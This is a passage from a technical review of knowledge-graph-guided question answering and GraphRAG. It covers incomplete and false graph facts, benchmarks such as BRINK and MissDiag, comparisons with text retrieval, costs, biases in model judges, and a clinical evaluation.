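Luo and colleagues describe this as a test on unseen graphs, but FreebaseQA uses the graph they trained the model on, so it tests only new questions. The other two graphs are new. Every result on them improved, but only by two to six questions. With GPT-4o-mini, the gain on the medical graph was four questions. Even if the graph corrected four wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, a result that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight. Luo and colleagues suggest that the medical gain is small because medical graphs require specialised knowledge, but they didn't test this explanation.

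Liu and colleagues tested CoG on Wikidata instead of Freebase, using the same WebQSP and CWQ questions. CoG still scored higher than its rivals, which they take as a sign of superior robustness, but its score also fell the most. On WebQSP it fell by 10.3 points, from 86.8% to 76.5%, while Plan-on-Graph fell by 8.2 and Think-on-Graph by 7.6. CoG's blueprints use Freebase's names for relations, which may explain the larger drop. Every system loses some points because not all entities have a match in Wikidata and the answer keys come from Freebase.

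Georgiev and colleagues, who include the three researchers behind GTSQA, made a milder change. They took retrievers trained on GTSQA with WikiKG2 and ran them on the full Wikidata, which has 116 million entities. They also removed two aids that GTSQA provides with each question but a user would not, namely the entities to start from and a small graph that is certain to contain the required triples.

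The table gives Hit on GTSQA with GPT-5 as the answering model. In UltRAG, the paper's own method, GPT-5 writes a query, and a neural network then estimates how likely each entity is to satisfy it. The network was not trained on GTSQA, though one of its three training graphs comes from Wikidata.

| System | WikiKG2, required triples guaranteed | WikiKG2, no guarantee | Full Wikidata | Full Wikidata, starting entities not given |
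|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs | 76.5 | 72.6 | 62.6 | 60.6 |
| SubgraphRAG | 84.3 | 74.0 | 63.3 | 58.6 |
| UltRAG | 92.7 | 90.8 | 86.7 | 72.9 |

Reasoning on Graphs and SubgraphRAG lost 10 to 11 points when they moved to the full Wikidata, while UltRAG lost only 4. But UltRAG lost another 14 when it had to find the starting entities itself. SubgraphRAG's advantage over GPT-5 with no graph, which scored 46.4, fell from 38 points in the easiest setting to 12 in the most realistic one.

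## What happens when the graph is incomplete or wrong?

Graph methods answer far fewer questions correctly when the graph lacks a necessary triple. A decoder restricted to the graph may then return a path that is grounded but irrelevant. A system can try to fill the gap from the model's memory, from patterns in the rest of the graph or from text, but each source can introduce false facts. If enough triples are missing, a model can do better without the graph.

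### Two ways to read a missing fact

A fact that is missing from the graph can be treated as false (the closed-world assumption) or as unknown (the open-world assumption). The closed-world assumption suits an airline's list of its own flights, because a flight that isn't on the list doesn't exist. It doesn't suit Freebase or Wikidata, because they can omit true facts, such as a person's birthplace.

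Programs that look for patterns in graphs often use a compromise called the partial completeness assumption. If the graph lists at least one value of a relation for an entity, they assume the graph lists all of them. If it lists none, they draw no conclusion. This works for birthplaces, since a person has only one. But if the graph lists only one of Ada's three children, the program will wrongly rule out the other two.

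A decoder that restricts the model to a prefix tree follows the closed-world reading in practice, because it gives every missing path zero probability. Suppose the question is which country Ada was born in. The graph records that she works in Geneva, that Geneva is in Switzerland and that Lyon is in France, but not that she was born in Lyon. The model still gives "born in" the highest probability as the first relation, but the decoder has to choose "works in", and the only two-hop path from there leads to Switzerland. With the same invented probabilities as before, that path scores only about 0.04. Beam search compares only permitted paths, and there are no others here, so the decoder returns this one, which is grounded in the graph but gives the wrong answer. A designer could avoid this by letting the decoder report that it found no suitable path, or by treating a very low score as a warning.

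Longer paths are more likely to have a gap, because they need more triples to be in the graph. Gaps also tend to cluster, since the graph may be missing most of the triples about a little-known person.

### What the graph alone cannot settle

Li and Song prove that no rule based only on the observed graph can keep every true path missing from the graph while rejecting every false one. Such a rule takes the question, the evidence and a candidate path as input, and outputs whether to keep the path.

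Suppose the question is when Lou Seal's team last won the World Series. The graph records that Lou Seal is the mascot of the San Francisco Giants but lacks the year of their latest win. In one possible world the year is 2014, and in another it is not. The evidence is the same in both, so the rule must either keep the path to 2014 in both worlds or reject it in both, and either decision is wrong in one of them. Better search of the same evidence can't prevent this error.

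The proof assumes that both worlds fit the evidence and that the rule has no other information. It shows that no such rule can be perfect, but a useful one might still be right 95% of the time. The proof no longer applies if the system can consult another source, such as a language model's unreliable memory, or if the graph is known to list every World Series winner. Li and Song accept hard constraints where the graph is known to be complete for the relevant entities, relations and period.

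Otherwise they recommend a penalty for missing support instead of a ban. If $P_0(\rho)$ is the probability that the model gives to path $\rho$, and $E(\rho)$ is a cost that rises as the path fits the graph less well, the new probability is

$$P(\rho)=\frac{P_0(\rho)\,e^{-\lambda E(\rho)}}{\sum_{\rho'}P_0(\rho')\,e^{-\lambda E(\rho')}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much influence the graph has. A path with a missing triple gets a finite cost, and one that the graph contradicts, for example by recording a different birthplace, should get a higher one.

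Suppose the model gives the path through Lyon to France a probability of 80% and the path through Geneva to Switzerland 20%. The graph contains the whole Geneva path, so that path has a penalty of 0, but it is missing a triple from the Lyon path, which therefore has a penalty of 2. With $\lambda=1$, France falls to 35% and Switzerland rises to 65%. With $\lambda=0.5$, France stays ahead at 60%. A hard constraint is equivalent to an infinite penalty and would reduce France to zero.

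The soft method can therefore still choose the wrong path, and someone has to set the penalty. But it keeps the right path available if the system searches again or checks another source. Li and Song also suggest that a system should abstain, or label its answer as unverified, when support is weak. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

### Can systems infer a fact that the graph no longer states?

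Deleting triples at random from a benchmark's graph lowers scores, but the deletions may simply have made some questions unanswerable. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, built a benchmark called BRINK that deletes the direct answer but leaves other evidence for it. They constructed it in three steps:

1. A program called AMIE3 searches a graph for rules, such as "if X has parent Z, and Z has child Y, then X has sibling Y".
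2. For each rule, another program finds up to 30 cases in which the graph contains both the premises and the conclusion. It deletes the conclusion and keeps the premises.
3. GPT-4 writes a question about each deleted triple. The answer key lists every correct answer in the original graph.

AMIE3 rates each rule by its confidence:

$$\text{confidence}=\frac{\text{cases where the graph has the premises and the conclusion}}{\text{cases where the graph has the premises}}$$

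The researchers kept rules with a confidence of at least 0.3, which is a low threshold, although missing facts in an incomplete graph can lower the measured confidence of good rules. As a result, the remaining evidence often suggests the answer without entailing it. In one example, person 139 is the father of person 14, and person 205 is the uncle of person 14. The rule predicts that 205 is 139's brother, but 205 could also be the mother's brother. Another rule predicts that the budget of *Annie Hall* was in US dollars because the film is American, the United States contains New York, and New York's GDP is in dollars. A system that declined to answer such questions because the evidence was inconclusive would lose points.

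BRINK uses three graphs: a small synthetic one of family relationships, a subset of Freebase called FB15k-237, and Wikidata5m, which has about 20 million triples. It has 42,265 questions in total. To check that the questions are answerable, the researchers gave GPT-4o the remaining path and the rule, and it found the deleted answer in 90% to 94% of cases.

Many questions have several correct answers, only one of which has lost its triple. The researchers therefore report what share of a system's correctly answered questions include that "hard" answer. Without this measure, Generate-on-Graph, a graph agent that uses the language model to supply missing triples, would look robust. On the family graph, it gave at least one correct answer to 60% of questions before the deletions and 58% after, but the share of these that included the hard answer fell from 96% to 28%.

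This share fell for all six main systems tested, on all three graphs. The table shows the F1 scores of these systems on Wikidata5m, as reported in *Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026). G-Retriever selects triples by their textual similarity to the question, and StructGPT lets a model look up facts through a fixed set of functions.

| System | Trained on BRINK questions | Complete graph | Incomplete graph |
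|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs and GNN-RAG | yes | 0.78–0.79 | 0.62–0.68 |
| G-Retriever | yes | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| StructGPT | no | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Plan-on-Graph | no | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Think-on-Graph | no | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The untrained systems lost about half their score. Reasoning on Graphs and GNN-RAG lost much less, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to training on incomplete graphs. However, Zhou and colleagues split the questions at random, so the training and test questions come from the same rules. The trained systems may have learned those rules rather than a general ability to reason around gaps. The untrained systems also ran on GPT-3.5, and a current model might do better.

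To separate inference from memory, the researchers replaced entity names with random numbers in most tests, since a model can't remember who the brother of person 139 is. Restoring the names raised scores considerably, while Freebase's official codes helped no more than random numbers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the systems rely heavily on memorised facts. Memory probably explains part of the improvement, but names also show whether an entity is a person or a place, which makes the graph easier to read.

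About 70% of the failures occurred because the system never retrieved a path that supported the answer. In the rest, it retrieved such a path but still answered wrongly. For example, when asked who Ian Holm's spouse was, one system retrieved a triple naming Penelope Wilton, but it also retrieved many irrelevant paths about his fellow award nominees and answered "Marriage".

### Which missing triples matter most

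Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, compared four ways of removing triples from the small graph that comes with each question in KGQAGen-10k:

- Random removal can delete any triple.
- Source-context removal deletes triples that contain an entity from the question but not an answer.
- Relation-level removal deletes triples of the most common relation, then of the next most common.
- Answer-adjacent removal deletes the triples closest to an answer, up to one hop away.

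They tested 13 systems on 1,050 questions, removing up to 30% of the triples each time. The table shows how many points F1 changed for six of the systems. NSM and ReaRev are older neural networks trained for this task, and Qwen2.5-7B simply read the triples in its prompt.

| System | F1, complete graph | Random | Source context | Relation level | Near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM | 46.7 | −3.0 | +24.1 | +5.2 | −12.1 |
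| ReaRev | 80.8 | −4.5 | +1.2 | −2.7 | −11.9 |
| StructGPT | 52.9 | −9.6 | +0.7 | −8.0 | −13.8 |
| Think-on-Graph | 79.5 | −7.0 | −3.9 | −6.0 | −11.4 |
| Generate-on-Graph | 81.7 | −12.1 | −2.3 | −8.9 | −19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.3 | −11.1 | −3.0 | −7.4 | −21.3 |

Removing triples near the answer hurt every system most, by 10 to 21 points. The four language models that read the triples directly lost an average of 26.7 points on the smallest graphs and 7.4 on the largest, which are more likely to contain another route to the answer. Unlike BRINK, MissDiag doesn't guarantee that the answer can still be inferred, so some of these losses may come from questions that the graph could no longer answer.

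Removing source context sometimes helped, most of all with NSM, whose F1 rose from 46.7 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that these triples distract the systems. But the method keeps every triple that contains an answer, so it mostly removes misleading triples. A real system couldn't do this without already knowing the answer. Removing source context may also do less damage because fewer triples qualify, which would mean it deletes less than 30% of the graph.

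### Letting the model supply missing facts

Generate-on-Graph fills gaps in the graph from the language model's memory. This works for well-known facts, but the model can invent a false triple, and later steps will then build on it.

Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, tested Generate-on-Graph on graphs from which 40% of the triples needed for each question had been deleted. With Qwen2.5-7B, it answered 39.3% of CWQ questions correctly, compared with 10.7% for Think-on-Graph and 13.0% for the model alone. Yet few of the triples it generated were right. Only 2.6% on CWQ and 13.5% on WebQSP exactly matched a deleted triple. These figures somewhat understate the triples' accuracy, because a triple can be true without matching a deleted one.

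The generated triples also contributed little to the correct answers. On CWQ, 66.1% of the correct answers could be reached through true triples still in the graph, and 30.5% came from the model without a path. Only 3.4% depended on a generated triple with no supporting text. The method's large lead over Think-on-Graph must come mostly from something else, such as a better search.

### Predicting missing triples from the rest of the graph

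Explore-over-Graph, the system that El Khatib and Difallah introduce, uses patterns in the graph instead of the model's memory. If Ada has no recorded birthplace, the system first looks at which relations people usually have. If $F[t,r]$ counts how often entities of type $t$ occur with relation $r$, the score of a relation for that type is

$$\psi(r)=\frac{F[t,r]}{\sum_k F[t,k]}$$

Many people in the graph have a birthplace but Ada doesn't, so the system treats "born in" as a relation she may be missing. To find an entity that completes the triple (Ada, born in, ?), it uses an embedding model, which represents each entity and relation as a list of numbers and is trained to give high scores to triples in the graph. The system ranks possible birthplaces by score, and a language model selects the most plausible ones.

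The ranking can be wrong in a predictable way. If many people who work in Geneva were also born there, Geneva may outrank Lyon. El Khatib and Difallah call this recovery "KG-grounded", but a predicted triple isn't in the graph, so a path that uses one isn't grounded in the sense used here.

The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. The incomplete graph is missing 40% of the triples on the paths to the answers. The column for no graph shows the same language model's score with a chain of thought.

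| Language model | Questions | No graph | Think-on-Graph, incomplete | Explore-over-Graph, incomplete | Explore-over-Graph, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | WebQSP | 76.0 | 63.4 | 77.6 | 83.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CWQ | 54.1 | 37.9 | 55.7 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | WebQSP | 79.1 | 78.6 | 83.8 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | CWQ | 74.0 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | WebQSP | 80.7 | 78.6 | 85.4 | 89.2 |
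| Claude Opus 4.8 | CWQ | 62.8 | 68.2 | 68.8 | 77.6 |

Explore-over-Graph beat Think-on-Graph in every row, but its lead over using no graph was sometimes small. On incomplete graphs, it beat the model alone by only 1.6 points on each benchmark with GPT-3.5 and by 1.9 points on CWQ with GPT-5.5, though El Khatib and Difallah describe its scores as well above the model's. When they removed 80% of the needed triples, GPT-3.5 scored 72.3% on WebQSP and 48.7% on CWQ, lower than without any graph.

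The predictions still helped. On WebQSP with 40% of the needed triples missing, turning off the embedding model lowered the score from 77.6% to 62.0%. On BRINK's Wikidata graph, F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.52 for Explore-over-Graph and to 0.34 for Plan-on-Graph, which also started at 0.71.

But the embedding model learns from the same incomplete graph, so its predictions get worse as more triples go missing and the system relies on them more. In a test on the first hop of WebQSP questions, the correct entity ranked 2nd on average with the complete graph, 15th with 40% of the needed triples missing, and 51st with 80% missing.

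Explore-over-Graph makes its predictions while answering a question and doesn't add them to the graph. In *Beyond Explicit Edges*, Gao and Metaxas (2026) explain why adding such links permanently is dangerous. A graph built from text may contain separate entities for "butterflies" and "female butterflies". Linking them helps a search move between related facts, but treating them as the same entity would imply that all butterflies, including males, lay eggs. Their system creates similarity links for one question at a time and has a language model discard those that don't fit.

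### Looking for missing triples in text

A system can also search documents for the missing fact and accept it only if a passage supports it. TGComplete, built by Kang and colleagues, does this with Wikipedia. When it reaches a gap in the graph, it retrieves passages, extracts a candidate and has a language model judge whether the passages entail it. If the support is too weak, TGComplete searches up to two more times before leaving the gap open.

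The researchers knew which triples they had deleted, so they could check whether textual support is a good sign that a triple is true. They searched all 6,040 articles in their collection for passages stating each correct triple that the systems had added. They found no such passage for 76% to 96% of these triples, depending on the benchmark, the system and how much they had deleted.

Sometimes both names appeared in one passage but for an unrelated reason. For example, the only text connecting English with Cyprus was about King James II of Cyprus, which doesn't show that people there speak English. The search also required a single passage to state the fact, so a fact spread over two passages counted as unsupported. A larger collection, or one that included tables, would probably reduce the share of true triples without support. Still, a system that treats unsupported triples as false would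 reject most of the true triples in this test.

TGComplete's triples matched deleted triples more often than Generate-on-Graph's did (15.2% against 2.6% on CWQ, and 21.4% against 13.5% on WebQSP). Kang and colleagues attribute this to the verification. But when they checked Generate-on-Graph's triples on CWQ, about 4% of both the correct and the incorrect ones had textual support, so textual support didn't help identify the correct ones. The improvement may come mainly from taking candidate triples from text.

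This caution leads TGComplete to discard many true facts. Of the triples it rejected, 24.4% were correct on CWQ and 50.2% on WebQSP. This didn't noticeably reduce the number of correct answers, since most of the rejected triples weren't needed. TGComplete and Generate-on-Graph also scored about the same (14.5% and 13.5%) on 200 questions that required recent facts, which are a more realistic gap in a graph than randomly deleted facts. TGComplete's main benefit is that a user can read the passage behind each added triple.

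### False triples

A false triple can do more harm than a missing one, because a path that uses it looks supported. Such a path can be grounded in the graph and still entail a wrong answer, as in the earlier example of the outdated French franc. A decoder restricted to the graph can't correct the error if the graph lacks the true fact.

Random errors may do little damage. When Kang and colleagues applied TGComplete's checks to the triples generated by Generate-on-Graph, the checks removed 89% of them on CWQ and 77% on WebQSP. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 and 2.0 points, respectively. If the many wrong triples among those removed had been causing wrong answers, accuracy should have risen.

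Someone who deliberately poisons a graph would choose triples that matter more. Anyone can edit Wikidata, for example, and a graph built automatically from web pages can inherit false claims planted there. The MissDiag results suggest that interfering close to the answer is most effective, though those results come from deleting true triples, not adding false ones.

A system can look for contradictions, but this works poorly if the graph is also incomplete. TGComplete assumes that 15 relations, including birthplace, have only one value. If the graph already has a value for one of these relations, TGComplete rejects any other. Suppose an attacker adds the triple (Ada, born in, Geneva) to a graph that lacks her real birthplace, Lyon. If TGComplete then finds a passage with the correct birthplace, it will reject the true fact because it conflicts with the false one.

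Soft methods offer some protection, which Li and Song quantify. Suppose a change to the graph alters the costs of the paths, and $\omega$ is the difference between the largest and smallest alteration. The probability of any answer can then shift by at most

$$\tanh\left(\frac{\lambda\omega}{2}\right)$$

If a planted triple lowers the cost of one false path from 2 to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, $\omega$ is 2. With $\lambda=1$, the false answer could gain up to 76 percentage points, so the guarantee is weak. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.1 limits the gain to 10 points, but it also limits the influence of true triples just as much.

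## Does graph guidance help with documents and practical work?

Graph guidance helps with some document questions, but less than the results on ready-made graphs suggest. When a program has to extract the graph from documents, graph methods do best on questions that draw on several passages. For simple facts, ordinary text retrieval does about as well or better, and it costs much less. When clinicians rated answers to patients' questions without knowing which system wrote them, adding a graph to text retrieval made no statistically significant difference to their ratings.

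### From documents to a graph

Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) splits documents into short passages, finds those closest in meaning to the question, and puts them in the prompt. This works well when one or two passages contain the answer, but badly for a question such as "What are the main themes of these documents?", which no small set of passages can answer.

Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, designed Microsoft's GraphRAG for such questions. It works in four steps:

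1. A language model reads the documents in chunks of 600 tokens. It lists the entities in each chunk and the relationships between them, with a short description of each.
2. A program merges entities that have exactly the same name, and gives more weight to relationships that recur.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the graph into communities of closely connected entities, and these into smaller ones. The language model writes a summary of each community.
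4. To answer a question, the model drafts partial answers from batches of summaries and rates each draft's helpfulness from 0 to 100. It then combines the most helpful drafts into a final answer.

Researchers now use "GraphRAG" for a family of methods. Microsoft's system also has a local search, which finds entities related to the question and retrieves their neighbourhood in the graph. HippoRAG2 uses the graph only to choose which original passages to retrieve, so the model still reads the source text.

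### How an extraction error reaches the answer

Edge and colleagues explain extraction with an example that shows how easily an unsupported fact can enter the graph. According to a short news text, Quantum Systems acquired the chipmaker NeoChip in 2016, and NeoChip's shares have just begun trading. The model is supposed to extract that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip "from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded". But the text doesn't mention Quantum Systems giving up its stake, and a parent company can keep a controlling share when a subsidiary goes public.

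If someone then asks who controls NeoChip, the system may retrieve this description, or a summary based on it, and answer that Quantum Systems no longer does. The answer follows from the graph, but the document doesn't support it. A path grounded in an extracted graph shows only that a model recorded those facts earlier.

*MemGraphRAG* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces other errors to extracting facts from each chunk separately. If one article names a company's old chief executive and another names the new one, the graph may contain both without dates. If one chunk calls a company "NeoChip" and another calls it "NC", matching by exact name creates two entities and breaks any path that should run through the company. The paper's system compares each new fact with earlier ones and returns to the source passages to settle conflicts.

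Extraction also adds irrelevant material. On a set of medical questions, one graph method retrieved more of the needed evidence than text retrieval (84.3% against 71.8%), but what it retrieved was much less relevant (38.5% against 62.9%). The graph methods in this test also gave less accurate answers than text retrieval. When Wu and colleagues filtered out 40% of the triples with rare patterns, accuracy barely changed (64.9% to 65.3%), so those triples had contributed little.

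Other facts are never extracted into the graph. Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, had GPT-4o-mini extract graphs for two standard question sets, and the graphs contained only about 66% of the answer entities. The documents still contain the missing facts, so these gaps are easy to fill, unlike gaps in a ready-made graph. But a system that reads only the triples can't use those facts.

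### Where graphs beat text retrieval

*DOTRAG* (2026) points out that it is often hard to tell what a graph contributes, because competing systems differ in their graphs, search methods and prompts all at once. Han and colleagues kept more of the setup fixed, with every method using passages of about 256 tokens, the same model to measure similarity of meaning, and the same model to write the answers.

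The table shows their results with Llama-3.1-8B. Answering most questions in Natural Questions takes one fact, while those in HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG take several. The last two columns show results for two subsets of MultiHop-RAG, questions about timing and questions that the documents can't answer. For the unanswerable questions, the system should report that it lacks the information.

| Method | Natural Questions (F1) | HotpotQA (F1) | MultiHop-RAG (accuracy) | Timing | Unanswerable |
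|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0% | 30.7% | 96.0% |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2% | 18.7% | 98.7% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0% | 50.6% | 80.1% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, community summaries | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4% | 53.3% | 19.3% |
| HippoRAG2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3% | 49.9% | 85.7% |

Text retrieval did best on single facts, and the better graph methods led by up to about three points on multi-hop questions. Their advantage was large only on questions about timing. Community summaries were risky when the documents did not contain the answer, since only 19% of the model's responses indicated this. Using the triples without any text gave the worst results on all three benchmarks.

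The local search also gave the model more text, with 9,770 tokens per MultiHop-RAG question against 3,631 for text retrieval. Han and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which text retrieval could fetch enough extra passages to match. With Llama-3.1-70B, this raised text retrieval from 65.8% to 71.0%, while the graph method scored 71.2%, so almost all of the graph's overall lead had come from the longer prompt. The researchers say that their main conclusions remain unchanged, and the graph kept a lead on questions about timing (49.1% against 43.7%).

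A better graph may restore some of that lead. When GPT-4o rather than GPT-4o-mini extracted the graph, the score with the 70-billion-parameter Llama rose to 75.1%, but the score with the smaller Llama didn't rise.

*When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark with four kinds of task. The simplest is finding a single fact, such as the region of France where Mont St. Michel is. The other three are combining facts, summarising scattered information, and writing something new, such as retelling a scene as a newspaper article. The documents are novels from before the twentieth century and medical guidelines. The table shows accuracy with GPT-4o-mini. The text-retrieval system here also used a reranker, a second model that reorders the passages by relevance.

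| Task | Novels: text | Novels: HippoRAG2 | Novels: Microsoft | Guidelines: text | Guidelines: HippoRAG2 | Guidelines: Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 60.9% | 60.1% | 49.3% | 64.7% | 66.3% | 38.6% |
| Combining facts | 42.9% | 53.4% | 50.9% | 58.6% | 62.0% | 47.0% |
| Summarising | 51.3% | 64.1% | 64.4% | 65.8% | 63.1% | 41.9% |
| Creative writing | 38.3% | 48.3% | 39.1% | 60.6% | 68.1% | 53.1% |

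HippoRAG2 tied with text retrieval on single facts from the novels and beat it by 10 to 13 points on the harder tasks. Longer prompts can't explain much of this lead, since HippoRAG2's prompts averaged 1,008 tokens and plain text retrieval's averaged 879. Its lead was smaller on the guidelines, and it lost on summaries. Microsoft's GraphRAG did worse than text retrieval on every guideline task.

Xiang and colleagues wrote their questions in a way that may favour graphs. They first turned the documents into a network of entities and relations, then built harder questions from larger pieces of that network. Questions that readers of a novel would ask might depend less on such relations.

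### What the graph costs

Preparing the MultiHop-RAG documents took Han and colleagues 135 seconds for text retrieval, 93 minutes for Microsoft's GraphRAG and 128 minutes for the triples. Edge and colleagues needed 281 minutes to process podcast transcripts of about a million tokens. The preparation happens only once if the documents stay the same, but new documents require more extraction and may change the summaries.

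HippoRAG2, the strongest graph method in several of these tests, is also expensive to run. On LongBench-v2, a set of questions about long documents, it used 220.6 million tokens in total, against 32.9 million for text retrieval. The difference in cost is probably larger than the difference in tokens, because nearly all of text retrieval's tokens went through a cheap model that only compares texts by meaning. HippoRAG2 scored higher than text retrieval on questions that spanned several documents (40.3% against 35.1%) but lower on questions about single documents (33.8% against 37.5%).

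Graph retrieval can produce very long prompts. Xiang and colleagues list average prompt lengths on the novels of about 4,200 tokens for Fast-GraphRAG, 38,700 for Microsoft's local search, 100,800 for LightRAG, which retrieves entities with their immediate neighbours, and 331,400 for Microsoft's community summaries. Elsewhere in the paper, they give much lower figures of about 10,000 for LightRAG and 40,000 for community summaries, so the exact lengths are uncertain. By either set of figures, these two systems use prompts many times longer than those for text retrieval.

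### Is the difficulty in retrieval or in reasoning?

A model can overlook retrieved evidence in a long prompt. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo, 2026) measured how often this happens with KET-RAG, which combines an extracted graph with text and keyword search. The tests used 500 questions from each of three multi-hop benchmarks. The retrieved material contained the correct answer for 77% to 91% of the questions, but Llama-3.1-8B answered only 24% to 67% correctly, depending on the benchmark, and Llama-3.3-70B 35% to 78%. In 73% to 84% of the smaller model's errors, the answer was in the prompt.

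A prompt can contain the answer without the facts that lead to it, so the researchers also checked whether it contained every intermediate entity needed to reach the answer. Reasoning failures still outnumbered retrieval failures in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark. But "reasoning failure" is a broad category that includes declining to answer, which the smaller model did on 52% of the questions in MuSiQue, the hardest benchmark.

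Zarrinkia and colleagues then changed only the prompt. In one version, they asked the model to split the question into simpler ones. In another, they asked it to write the question as a short graph query and trace each part through the retrieved text. For the question about Ada's currency, the query would look for Ada's birthplace, the country that contains it, and that country's currency.

| Prompt | HotpotQA, 8B | MuSiQue, 8B | 2WikiMultiHopQA, 8B | HotpotQA, 70B | MuSiQue, 70B | 2WikiMultiHopQA, 70B |
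|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 67.0% | 23.6% | 31.4% | 78.0% | 35.2% | 48.8% |
| Split into simpler questions | 75.6% | 37.0% | 52.6% | 79.8% | 38.2% | 56.4% |
| Write and trace a graph query | 70.6% | 28.8% | 45.6% | 80.2% | 43.8% | 61.0% |

Reasoning through either graph queries or ordinary questions helped in every case. The larger model did better with graph queries, while the smaller one, which more often wrote malformed queries, did better with ordinary questions. Much of the "bottleneck" therefore came from asking models to answer without working through the steps, and a small model can work through them without a graph-shaped format.

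The researchers repeated the experiment with LightRAG, and the graph query again helped, by 2 to 8 points with the larger model. Their other proposal, cutting the prompt by about 60% to keep only material close to the question in the graph, helped some versions of KET-RAG but lowered almost every score with LightRAG, in one case from 82.0% to 64.8%. No independent group seems to have replicated the work yet.

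The study doesn't compare graphs with ordinary text retrieval, so it can't show that graphs cause the problem. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) also describes models giving wrong answers when the evidence is present. It traces how information moves inside the model and finds that evidence is processed more deeply and more widely when the answer is correct. Retrieval can still be the main obstacle for other systems, as the KGQAGen-10k results suggested.

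### How researchers judge long answers

Broad questions about a document collection have no reference answers, so researchers usually use a language model to pick the better of two answers. Edge and colleagues did this with 125 questions on each of two collections, one of podcasts and one of news. GraphRAG's answers beat those from text retrieval on comprehensiveness 72% to 83% of the time, but text retrieval's answers were rated more direct.

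They also tested a version that summarised the source texts batch by batch, with no graph. Against this control, the best graph versions won only 57% of comparisons on podcasts and 64% on news. The graph versions averaged 32 to 34 factual claims per answer, compared with 31 to 33 for the control and 25 to 27 for text retrieval. The difference between the graph versions and the control was not statistically significant, which Liu and colleagues also stress in their survey of graph methods. Most of the gain therefore came from covering the whole collection. The graph more clearly improved efficiency. Answering from its top-level summaries took over 97% fewer tokens per question than reading all the source texts, with a modest loss of quality.

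Model judges also have biases that can make a system appear better when it isn't. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, had LightRAG answer the same questions twice and compared the two sets of answers. GPT-4o-mini preferred one set 90% of the time because the answers in that set were longer and came first in the prompt. Even with the order balanced, a length difference of 25 tokens in answers of about 200 tokens could produce a win-rate gap of more than 50 points.

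To correct for this, Zeng and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, allowed ties, repeated the comparison 25 times, and had the system with the shorter answer write a longer one. They also replaced the vague questions common in earlier tests. For example, a system that had read only a Harry Potter novel was asked how to predict box office success. LightRAG's developers had reported that it beat text retrieval 66.7% of the time on a collection about agriculture. In the new test, it won 39.1% of the time and text retrieval won more often. Fast-GraphRAG still beat text retrieval, but by less than 10 percentage points. One drawback of making the answers equally long is that a user may prefer the shorter one.

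Han and colleagues found the same sensitivity to order with meeting summaries. GPT-4o judged the local graph search more comprehensive than text retrieval 97% of the time in one order and 12% in the other. The newer GPT-5.4 varied less, at 44% and 12%. Averaged over both orders, GPT-5.4 preferred community summaries for comprehensiveness only 3% of the time, which differs sharply from the results of Edge and colleagues. At least part of the difference is due to the questions, which were about specific people and events instead of broad themes.

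None of these preferences shows whether an answer is coherent. If an answer stated that NeoChip has been independent since its shares began trading, and later that Quantum Systems controls it, a count of claims would credit both statements. Edge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare how often the systems made things up. Judges in such tests also see only the answers, not the retrieved facts, as TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026) note in *TRIAGE*, so they can miss a failed search when the model fills the gap from memory.

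Xiang and colleagues come closest to measuring logical coherence directly. For the creative tasks, they scored how far the retrieved material supported the points in each answer. On the novels, text retrieval scored 49% and the graph methods between 50% and 72%. On the guidelines, text retrieval scored 37% and the graph methods between 31% and 79%. LightRAG scored highest on the guidelines, but its prompts were also about 100 times as long as text retrieval's, and longer prompts contain more text that could support a statement. This score can help identify unsupported claims, but none of these four studies counted contradictions within an answer or tested separately whether its conclusions followed from its premises.

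### Tests with clinicians

*Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The researchers wrote 250 questions of the kind patients might ask after surgery, for example about driving or wound care, including 20 that signalled an emergency and 30 on unrelated topics. Three systems, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered them from the same documents. Three clinicians then rated all 750 answers without knowing which system had produced them.

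The clinicians judged 96.8% of answers accurate for a hybrid of graph and text retrieval, 94.8% for text retrieval alone, and 56.0% for the graph alone. The hybrid and text retrieval differed on five questions, all in the hybrid's favour, but the difference was not statistically significant. In 112 of its 250 outputs, the hybrid copied the text-retrieval answer word for word where it would otherwise have declined to answer, which limited how much the graph could help or harm. The hybrid also searched the text a second time, so even the five extra correct answers may not be due to the graph.

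A program built this study's simple graph using fixed rules, and a better graph would probably have scored above 56% on its own. Both leading systems handled only 15 of the 20 emergencies correctly, and Prabha and colleagues advise against using them without a clinician's review. A model judge estimated slightly less hallucination for the hybrid than for text retrieval (0.108 against 0.132), but this difference was not significant either.

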